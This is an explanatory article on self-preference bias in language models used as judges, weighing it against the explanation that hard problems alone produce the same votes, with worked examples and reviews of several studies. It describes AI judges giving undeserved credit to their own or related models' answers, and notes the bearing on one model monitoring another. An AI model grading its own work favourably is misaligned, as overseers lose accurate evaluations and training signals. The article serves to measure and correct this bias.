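# Self-preference or a hard problem: telling apart two explanations of the same AI failure

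## How a model judges answers, including its own

Language models now routinely grade text written by other language models. A model in this role, called a judge, receives a question with one or more answers and returns a preference or a score. Researchers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same answer in 85% of comparisons, while two humans did so in 81%. But the same models are often used both to write answers and to grade them, so a judge may well grade its own answers.

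Suppose a model is asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The right answer is 19, but the model counts the endpoints by mistake and answers 21. Later, it judges two anonymous answers to the same question side by side, its own 21 and another model's 19, and votes for 21.

The model may favour that answer because the answer is its own, which is the self-reference explanation. Under the difficulty explanation, the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on this problem and would have voted for 21 whoever wrote it. Both explanations predict the same vote, so we cannot use the vote to tell which is correct. Even a thousand votes like it would not help, because they would all come from problems the model has already failed.

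The difficulty explanation is plausible, because GPT-4 has accepted wrong answers that it did not write. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten maths questions with answers from two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

### The procedure

Most experiments on this question resemble the one in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). That experiment is easiest to follow with maths problems that have an answer key.

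The judge and another model first answer the same problems separately. The other model's answer, called the reference answer, competes with the judge's own. Chen and colleagues tested eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each against the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents makes the judges comparable, because a judge that faced weaker opponents could vote for itself more often for that reason alone.

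The model next receives the judging prompt, which contains an instruction to act as an impartial judge, the problem, and the two answers under the headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It may reply only with A, B, or T for a tie. The prompt doesn't identify either answer as the judge's own, and the judge has no record of having worked on the problem because the prompt starts a fresh conversation. "Own" therefore means only that the same underlying model produced the answer and the verdict in response to different prompts, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

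The experimenter then records either a vote or a vote probability. Before a language model outputs a letter, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One can take the letter it outputs as the vote, or read off the probabilities behind it. Panickssery and colleagues take the probabilities of the two option labels and rescale them to sum to one. If the model puts 0.6 on the label of its own answer and 0.2 on the label of the other, its vote probability for itself is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the same kind of quantity as

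s(x, A, B) = P(vote = A | x, A, B),

the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B on problem x. They average it over all problems to get the judge's overall score for preferring itself. Probabilities carry more information than votes do. A judge at 0.51 and a judge at 0.99 cast the same vote, though one of them is close to flipping a coin.

The order of the answers also affects which one a judge prefers. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the judge saw two very similar answers and had little reason to prefer either. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 30%. In the summary comparisons of Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the two texts reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. Those are old models, but *MM-JudgeBias*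 (2026) still finds sensitivity to order in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

So the experimenter shows every pair twice, the second time in reverse order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this the most common remedy for position bias. Research groups combine the two verdicts differently, though:

- Zheng and colleagues award a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie.
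- Chen and colleagues are more lenient. If the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, the winner stands, and only two opposite winners make a tie.
- Panickssery and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues average the two probabilities.

The choice between averaging probabilities and counting votes can change how much a judge appears to favour its own answer. A judge that ignored the content and gave 0.9 to whichever answer came first would give its own answer 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5. On the probability scale, it would appear to give its own answer half its support, even when that answer was wrong. Under either voting rule, the same judge would record only ties and never vote for itself. Swapping the order cancels the advantage of coming first, but the result still doesn't reflect the content of the answers.

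The last step is to compare the judge's verdict with the ground truth, an independent assessment of which answer is better. For maths, a program checks the final answer against the key, and for code, it runs the function on a set of tests. Summaries, translations and chat replies have no key, so the ground truth has to come from people or from a panel of outside models. A panel is weaker evidence. Roytburg and colleagues, who use one for their open-ended tasks, caution that its labels may be biased in other ways even if they are free of self-preference.

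An experimenter who knows the correct answers can pick out the pairs in which exactly one answer is right, then narrow those to the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong. The vote for 21 came from a pair in this narrower group.

### Comparing, scoring and checking criteria

Everything so far describes pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks one. A practical drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and twelve make 66.

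Direct scoring avoids that because the judge scores one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. Zheng and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10 in their prompt. Panickssery and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 5 and weight each score by its probability, so a judge that puts half its probability on 4 and half on 5 gives a rating of 4.5. Zheng and colleagues warn that without a second answer for comparison, the judge may miss small differences, and that absolute scores will probably shift if someone replaces the judge model.

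In the third format, the judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks one by one with a yes or a no. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this format on three benchmarks. In IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, a criterion might be that the reply contains no commas, which a program can verify. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they made passing each hidden unit test a criterion. HealthBench covers medical conversations and has 48,562 criteria. Some concern accuracy, and others concern more subjective qualities such as tone. Some criteria are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points.

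A judge can favour itself in any of these formats. In a pairwise comparison, it votes for its own answer when the other is better. Under direct scoring, it gives its own answer a higher score than the answer deserves, and on a rubric it says "yes" to a criterion that its answer fails. Pombal and colleagues found some self-preference even on yes-or-no questions about commas, though on IFEval it was much milder than in pairwise comparison and about as strong as under direct scoring. They conjecture that a judge can spot its own text more easily when two texts are side by side. This relies on the self-reference explanation.

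### Favouring a text and recognising it

More people break their wrists on days when shops sell a lot of road salt, because people buy salt when it is icy and also slip on the ice. Ice is a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so creates or distorts the link between them.

Several things can distort the link between a judge having written an answer and voting for it. One is quality. A strong model often writes the better answer, and a fair judge would pick that answer too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection against studies that simply ask a model whether its own text beats another model's. Style is harder to deal with. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that style and quality inevitably mix in generated text. Zheng and colleagues had already found that it is hard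 to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also making it better or worse. The confounder behind the vote for 21 is difficulty, since a problem that is too hard for a model to solve may also be too hard for it to judge.

Researchers use "self-preference" for different quantities. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. Chen and colleagues first count every vote a judge casts for itself, deserved or not, and sort the votes afterwards. Panickssery and colleagues count a preference as self-preference only if human graders find the texts equally good. Roytburg and colleagues define it more narrowly still, as the extra probability that a judge gives to its own inferior answer compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model.

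Suppose a judge votes for wrong answers half the time, whether they are its own or another model's. Its self-preference is zero as Roytburg and colleagues define it, although a raw count would show it preferring itself in 50% of the cases where it should not.

The narrow sense of self-preference is the one relevant to the two explanations. In this sense, self-preference is the extra favour a judge gives an answer because the answer is its own or resembles its own. The raw rate at which a judge votes for itself is an imperfect measure of this because confounders also affect it. The definition includes resemblance because a judge may also favour answers from related models. Pombal and colleagues measure self-preference for a judge's own outputs and for those of its model family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for it in panels where no judge scores its own answers.

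Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. The test for it uses the same pairs but asks the model which of the two texts it wrote. Panickssery and colleagues stress that self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. A judge might prefer its own phrasing because it is familiar, yet fail to identify it when asked, so a vote for 21 doesn't prove that the judge knew who wrote that answer. A judge might also identify its own answers reliably and still grade them fairly.

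Early work raised these possibilities but could not separate them. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human graders gave it, and that Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias existed. A year later, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries more than human judgements of those summaries justified, and argued from a fine-tuning study that the models did so because they recognised their own writing.

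### Why the distinction matters

Judges' verdicts are used to rank models on benchmarks. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a group of judges, which could be enough to change the order of leading models. Verdicts are also used in training, for instance when a developer rewards a model for answers that a judge rates highly. If the judge is the same model and favours its own habits, training can reinforce those habits without improving the model's work. An incompetent judge also does damage, but its mistakes do not depend on whose answer it is grading.

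The two faults need different repairs. If a judge favours itself, an unrelated model can do the grading, or several models can vote. Pombal and colleagues tried a committee of judges from five model families, which reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it. If the judge cannot do the maths, however, replacing it with an equally weak model won't fix the errors. The judge needs help with the problem, or a stronger model has to take over. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well a model performs a task before trusting it to grade others on that task. Roytburg and colleagues worry that developers may apply a remedy for self-preference to votes that actually result from uncertainty.

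Self-preference is also of interest beyond grading, because some researchers have taken it as evidence of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The prompt is anonymous, so a judge that favours an answer because it is its own must be drawing on something about itself that the prompt did not supply. This would matter wherever developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. But the inference depends entirely on the self-reference explanation, because a judge that would have voted for 21 whoever wrote it has shown only that it miscounts integers.

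## Why a hard problem produces the same vote as favouritism

A hard problem makes a model more likely to answer incorrectly, and more likely to choose the wrong answer when it later compares two. Neither effect depends on who wrote the answers. Self-preference would be a separate effect, in which the model favours an answer because it wrote it.

Keeping only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong therefore fills the sample with hard problems, which the judge would do badly on no matter who wrote the answers. In the road-salt example, this is the same as counting broken wrists only on days when shops sell a lot of salt. Those days are mostly icy, so the count will be high even though salt doesn't cause the injuries.

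Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who gets the same question in a written exam and a multiple-choice exam. A student who couldn't work out the answer in the written exam may guess in the multiple-choice one, or rely on superficial cues.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge that failed to produce 19 might still recognise it as correct. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has evidence on this from answers that the judge did not write. A smaller model tried to repair corrupted responses, once with a user's feedback and once without. A larger model then chose between the two attempts in cases where only the one with feedback had succeeded. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on queries where it could make the repair unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it could not. Its error rate more than doubled,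 from 12.3% to 27.8%, even though none of its own text was in the comparison. But it was still right in most of the cases it couldn't solve, so the student analogy has limits. A judge that fails a problem is worse at judging answers to it, but it isn't always guessing.

### A judge that ignores authorship

An invented example shows how large an effect the selection can have by itself. A judge answers 1,000 problems, of which 700 are easy for it and 300 are hard. The reference answer is always right. The judge ignores who wrote an answer, so its chance of voting for a wrong one depends only on whether the problem is easy or hard.

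| Invented numbers | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the judge's own answer is wrong | 5% | 60% | 21.5% |
| Number of its own wrong answers | 35 | 180 | 215 |
| Chance of a vote for a wrong answer over the right one | 5% | 50% | 18.5% |
| Votes for its own wrong answer | about 2 | 90 | about 92 |

If the judge saw a wrong answer next to the right one on all 1,000 problems, it would vote for the wrong one 185 times, or 18.5% of the time. An experimenter who keeps only the 215 problems that the judge itself got wrong will see about 92 votes for the wrong answer, a rate of 43%. The judge is the same in both cases. What differs is the mix of problems: hard ones make up 30% of the full set but 84% of the selected one. Written out, the rate in the selected set is

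P(wrong vote | own answer wrong) = 0.163 × 0.05 + 0.837 × 0.50 = 0.427,

where 0.163 and 0.837 are the shares of easy and hard problems among the judge's failures. Selecting on failure changes these shares. Favouritism would change the other two numbers, the chances of a wrong vote.

A judge with some real self-preference might vote for its own wrong answer on 60% of hard problems instead of 50%. It would then cast 108 such votes on the hard problems and about 2 on the easy ones, raising its overall rate to 51%. Favouritism would account for only 18 of those 110 votes, or about 8 of the 51 percentage points.

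Finding those 8 points requires comparing the 51% with 43%, the rate at which this judge would vote for somebody else's wrong answers on the same 215 problems. Subtracting 18.5%, the rate for unselected problems, would put the favouritism at more than 32 points, about four times its true size. Subtracting 50%, because a judge with no idea would guess at random, would leave only 1 point. Roytburg and colleagues try to measure the rate for somebody else's wrong answers directly, using proxy answers from other models.

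Comparing problems of equal difficulty would work in the invented example, where there are only two kinds of problem and everyone knows which is which. It is harder with real problems, because their difficulty varies continuously and a label such as "level 5" only roughly captures how hard a problem is for this particular judge. Even among problems with the same label, the ones the judge got wrong will tend to be the harder ones for it.

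### Confident mistakes

The judge in the example guesses on hard problems, so without favouritism its rate can't go above 50%. Real judges often exceed that. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86% of cases on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and in 73% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions they use to test factual knowledge. Their voting rule makes guessing an even worse explanation of these figures, because a judge that flipped a coin in each order and never declared a tie would pick its own answer both times in only a quarter of cases.

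A judge with a rate of 86% may not be favouring itself, because a model can also fail a problem by being confidently wrong about it. If the model that miscounted the endpoints makes the same mistake when it judges, 21 will look right and 19 will look wrong. This is a shared misconception, one false belief that leads to both the wrong answer and the vote for it. The judge would vote for 21 just as confidently if another model or a person had written it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a case of this kind in programming, where a judge approved another model's faulty code and made variants of the same error when it attempted the task.

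Misconceptions can push the rate in the invented example well above half. Suppose 120 of the judge's 180 mistakes on hard problems come from misconceptions, and it votes for those wrong answers 95% of the time but still guesses on the other 60. It then votes for its own wrong answer on 114 + 30 + 2 = 146 of the 215 problems, or 68%, even though authorship plays no part. A rate above 50% therefore rules out pure guessing but does not establish self-preference.

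The results of Roytburg and colleagues include a real case of this, on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-70B got wrong and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B got right. As a judge, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 89%. When other models' wrong answers took their place, the average was about 90%. Someone who saw only the first figure would have taken it for strong favouritism. The sample must be small, since a model of that size seldom succeeds where one seventy times larger fails.

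### Mistakes that models have in common

A misconception can explain votes for other models' answers only if different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models.

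Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading all the others. Models less accurate than the judge received inflated scores, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. More accurate models lost points on questions they got right and the judge got wrong. Some judges substantially inflated the scores of models from their own company, which Kim and colleagues connect with worries about self-preference. However, this procedure only compares the chosen options. The judge reads no text, so it can't recognise a style or favour an author. A model graded against its own answers would get a perfect score simply because the answers match.

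Judges that do read the answers also score similar models higher. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a key. They measured how similar each model was to the judge from multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

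Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and chance agreement is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. If observed agreement is 70% and chance agreement is 50%, the models' similarity is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

The correlation between this similarity and the judge's scores averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, but so might a shared way of writing. The similarity measure covers a model's answers as a whole, so it can't show whether the mistakes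 a judge let through were ones it would have made itself.

A judge that miscounts and arrives at 21 will vote for another model's 21 because it evaluates 21 as correct. It would do so whatever the style of the answer, so this vote belongs with the difficulty explanation. Goel and colleagues describe their result as a generalisation of self-preference, which does cover favour for answers that resemble the judge's own, as the other model's 21 does. The vote would be self-preference if the judge supported its own version of the mistake more than another model's version.

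The distinction also affects whether a committee of judges will help. Outside models won't favour the judge's answer as their own, but they may share its misconceptions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for equally correlated votes, ten such judges carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones, which matches the paper's estimate. The same problem arises when a panel of models supplies the ground truth. If the panel makes the judge's mistake, the experimenter will record an undeserved vote as deserved, and some real errors will drop out of the sample.

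### When the weaker model is right

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of judges failing badly on answers they did not write. The study used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered maths questions from three sets: school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (AQUA-RAT) and the hardest levels of a competition set (MATH). Each model then judged answers from every pair of models, in both orders. It could reply that the first answer was correct, the second was, both were or neither was.

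When exactly one of two answers was correct, Llama 3.1 70B, acting as judge, picked it 78% of the time on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH. Its accuracy varied widely depending on which model had written the correct answer. It sometimes approached 100% when that was the model with the higher accuracy on that set of questions, but was often below 20% when it was the less accurate model. Across pairs of models, the gap in accuracy between the two accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judge's accuracy.

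The judge's own answers can explain only a small part of this. Eight models give 56 ways to pair a model that is right with a different model that is wrong. For any one judge, the wrong answer is its own in 7 of them, and in 42 both answers come from other models. Stephan and colleagues list the three worst results for Llama 3.1 70B as a judge:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Question set | Right verdicts | Sample |
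|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 15% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B (the judge) | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

Only the last row involves the judge's own mistakes, and it is hardly worse than the other two. These samples are tiny, and they probably count each question twice, once for each order, because another of the MATH samples has 1,655 entries when the set has only 1,516 questions. The judge may also have replied that both answers were correct or that neither was, so 15% accuracy doesn't mean that 85% of the votes went to the wrong answer.

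Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge. As evidence, they predicted 70% to 75% of the four main judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. But selection may also contribute. Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B both solve 93% of GSM8K. The few questions Qwen gets wrong are likely to be among the hardest for Llama as well, which would explain why Llama judges them badly. Gemma 2 2B fails 62% of the same set, including many questions that are easy for the judge. Gemma could also have reached some of its correct answers by luck, with poor working that a judge would reasonably distrust. The data don't separate these possibilities, but none of them requires the judge to favour itself.

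### What would tell the explanations apart

A vote for one's own answer can come from at least four sources. The answer may be better, which explains many votes in unsorted data but none where the judge's answer is worse. The judge may also be guessing, may share the misconception behind the answer, or may favour itself. Several of these can operate at once, so an experiment has to test for a change in the rate of such votes rather than rely on any single vote.

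The table lists what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Some of these changes are hard to make separately. For example, replacing the judge's own wrong answer, 21, with another model's wrong answer, 20, changes both the author and the mistake. A judge that counts the endpoints would reject 20 as well as the correct answer, 19, so its support for the wrong answer could fall even if it has no self-preference.

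A judge that favours familiar phrasing may ignore a label in the prompt that describes the author, while an unsure judge may follow the label because it has little else to go on.

| Explanation | Another author, same content and quality | A different wrong answer | A different author named in the prompt | Help with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | No change | Votes fall, because the answer is now worse | No change | Votes for the better answer stay high or rise |
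| Guessing | No change | Little change, unless the new mistake is easier to spot | Little change, unless the judge uses the label as a clue | Votes for the wrong answer fall |
| Shared misconception | No change | Votes fall if the new answer does not fit the misconception | Little change while the judge is confident | Votes fall if the help corrects the misconception |
| Self-preference | Votes fall, but less if the new text resembles the judge's own | The extra favour remains if the judge wrote the new answer too | Votes follow the label if the judge relies on it, but not if it relies on style | Some extra favour for its own answer may remain |

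## Checking the vote against real quality

To allow for the possibility that a judge's own answers are simply better, an experimenter can compare its support for them with how often they deserve to win. Roytburg and colleagues write the comparison as

Bias = SP − Acc.

SP is the judge's average vote probability for its own answer. Acc is the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better according to the ground truth. A judge that gave its own answer a probability of 1 when it was better and 0 when it was worse would have a bias of zero, however often its answers won.

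The bias combines two kinds of error. When the judge's own answer is better, its average vote probability for that answer is the legitimate rate. When its own answer is worse, the same average is the harmful rate. SP is the weighted average of the two:

SP = Acc × legitimate rate + (1 − Acc) × harmful rate.

Subtracting Acc from both sides and rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × harmful rate − Acc × (1 − legitimate rate).

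Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, its legitimate rate is 0.85 and its harmful rate is 0.45. Then SP is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.69, and the bias is 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09. This equals the unearned credit (0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18) minus the unrecognised merit (0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09).

Because the two terms have opposite signs, they can cancel out. If the legitimate rate in this example dropped to 0.70, unrecognised merit would rise to 0.18 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still support its own worse answers as often as before. Roytburg and colleagues therefore look at the harmful rate by itself.

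A judge's inability to tell good answers from bad ones also affects its overall bias. A judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 has no preference, but its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That is zero against an equal opponent, +0.40 if the judge's own answers win only 10% of comparisons, and −0.40 if they win 90%.

### Maths, facts and code

Chen and colleagues used three sets of problems with checkable answers: MATH500, a random sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, and MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks with tests. For each of their eleven judges, they measured how well it solved the problems and how often it picked the right answer from a pair in which exactly one was right. Judges that were better at solving the problems also picked the right answer more often, with correlations of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. They also voted for their own answers more often, with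 correlations of 0.801, 0.817 and 0.771, respectively.

Chen and colleagues then measured how often each judge's own answer was correct when the judge voted for it, again using only pairs with one right answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share was about 97% on MATH500. For the small Llama-3.2-3B, it was 52% on MATH500 and 33% on MMLU. They conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

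This share differs from the legitimate rate in the formula. In the worked example, 0.51 of the judge's 0.69 support for itself is deserved, a share of 74%, while the legitimate rate is 85%. The share also depends heavily on how good the judge's own answers are. A judge that always voted for itself without reading the answers would have a share of 97% if its own answer was the right one in 97% of the pairs.

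Chen and colleagues' measure of judging accuracy has the same weakness, because every pair contains the judge's own answer. When Qwen2.5-72B is compared with Llama-3.2-1B and only one of them is right, it is nearly always Qwen, so Qwen would look like an excellent judge if it voted for itself every time. Some of the correlation between solving and judging could therefore arise without any skill at judging.

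The harmful rate doesn't reward blind voting, since a judge that always chose itself would score 100%. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, which counts votes instead of averaging probabilities, is an average over Chen and colleagues' seven opponents, each with equal weight:

| Opponent | How often Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% against each |
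| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Mistral-Small | 50% |

The five 100% figures, all against weaker opponents, probably come from very few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from this judge. Its average probability of voting for those answers was 54%, which suggests much weaker support than 86% does.

Two of the published rates also can't both be true of the same verdicts. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B has a harmful rate of 100%, yet 100% of its votes for itself went to correct answers. One of the calculations may have treated ties differently. If the harmful rate leaves ties out, a judge that guessed would score about 50%, not the 25% implied by the stated voting rule. The 86% would still be too high to be explained by guessing, but by a smaller margin.

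Among the eleven judges, the harmful rate tended to rise with solving ability on MATH500 and MMLU, and more weakly on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that capable models are overconfident when they are wrong. The trend has large exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B has a harmful rate of only 34% on MATH500, though on MMLU it is level with Qwen2.5-72B.

The difficulty explanation also predicts a rising trend, because a strong model fails only the hardest problems. In Roytburg and colleagues' reproduction, Llama-3.2-3B gave 144 wrong answers on MATH500 and Qwen2.5-72B gave 20. The two judges' harmful rates were therefore measured on different sets of problems, and the stronger judge's set is harder.

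An answer key lets researchers exclude the votes that the judge's own answers deserved, but the harmful rate still mixes guessing, shared misconceptions and self-preference. Two results suggest that guessing and shared misconceptions matter. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful rate fell when the judge reasoned before voting, and Roytburg and colleagues found that most of the apparent self-preference disappeared when they compared it with votes for other models' wrong answers.

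### Two judges and a third

Many tasks have no answer key, so one might hope to rely instead on two models scoring their own and each other's answers. Suppose A gives its own answer 8 and B's answer 6, while B gives A's answer 7 and its own 6. Both models score A's answer higher, A by 2 points and B by 1.

Let q be the real difference in quality, a the points that A adds to its own answer, and b the points that B adds to its own. Then

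q + a = 2 and q − b = 1, so a + b = 1.

A difference in strictness between the judges doesn't matter, because marking everything a point lower leaves the gap unchanged. But the two equations contain three unknowns, so they give only the sum of both models' self-preference. All of the favouritism comes from A if the real difference is 1, all of it comes from B if the difference is 2, and half comes from each if it is 1.5.

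A neutral third judge can supply q. *Beyond the Surface* uses a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and calls their majority vote the gold judgment. The answers came from 500 prompts in each of three sets: AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of German-to-English translations. The study's DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers. This is the same subtraction as SP − Acc, with the panel in place of the answer key.

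One comparison on AlpacaEval works like the invented example. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers. Qwen won 52.3% of the comparisons by its own votes and 50.0% by Llama's. The difference of 2.3 points is the sum of the two models' self-preference. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the panel, one could easily have blamed Qwen for the difference. With 500 prompts, though, 2.2 points is only 11 comparisons.

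The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 AlpacaEval prompts, human annotators and the panel gave Llama-3.1-70B similar win rates over the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (63% and 66%), but they picked the same winner on only 74 of the prompts. With those win rates, they would have agreed on about 54 by chance. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.74 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.43.

### Bias or bad judgement

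The DBG score is based on a model in which a judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer its own answer with probability σ(δ), and the score averages the difference between these two probabilities.

The same bias has less effect when one answer is much better. With b = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the answers are equally good, but only from 0.95 to 0.97 when δ is 3. This makes DBG scores from even and lopsided contests hard to compare.

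A more serious problem is that this model assumes a judge always perceives δ correctly and errs only by adding a bonus for itself. If a judge can't perceive the difference in quality, the score counts the judge's mistakes as bias.

This affects one of the study's main findings, that larger models show less self-preference. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes each judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The DBG score was 41.7% for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. *Beyond the Surface* suggests that larger models may simply judge better.

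That would be enough to produce the result without any difference in self-preference. A small model whose answers should win 8% of the time, but which picks winners at random, would give itself a win rate of 50%, for a DBG score of 42%. An equally random judge whose answers should win half the time would score zero. Roytburg and colleagues reused the study's published answers and labels, and found that the smallest Qwen model gave its own inferior AlpacaEval answers an average vote probability of 49.8%, as one would expect from a judge that can't tell the answers apart.

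The same arithmetic helps explain why Chen and colleagues found more harmful self-preference in larger models while *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in them overall. Chen and colleagues look only at the judge's failures, which are fewer and involve harder problems when the judge is a strong model. The DBG score in *Beyond the Surface* covers all comparisons, so a weak model has many more chances to give itself an undeserved win.

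*Beyond the Surface* also tested the effect of style. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same lively or humorous manner, and the experimenters removed it from the panel of judges for this test. In a contest between the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B (before training as assistants), the more "attractive" style reduced their scores from 3.3% to 1.4% and from 18.7% to 7.2%, respectively. If a judge favours its own way of writing, erasing that style should lower its score. But the rewriting may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the two models, which would lower a random judge's score too.

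### Separating strictness from self-preference

When judges give scores instead of choosing a winner, a strict judge may score its own answer below the human rating even if it favours itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this using a regression, a formula fitted to all the scores at once:

judge's score = constant + strictness + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own answer + bonus for own family + adjustment for the quality rated + error.

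Strictness is a fixed amount for each judge. Sensitivity is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one. The bonus for its own answer applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when a related model did. In the paper's illustration, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25 for its own answer scores two answers that people each rated 0.5. It gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

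They fitted the formula to 5,364 answers from nine models on 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the same nine models judged the answers too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave their own almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also gave a bonus to answers from other models in their own families.

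Most of these effects are small, but they can change the models' ranking because the judges' average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bonus.

The bonus is only as reliable as the human scores. If the judge notices a real advantage in a model's answers that the raters overlook, the regression will count that advantage as self-preference. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all scores were high, so much of that agreement would have arisen by chance. After correction for chance, average agreement was 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from other language models instead of humans, and the main results held.

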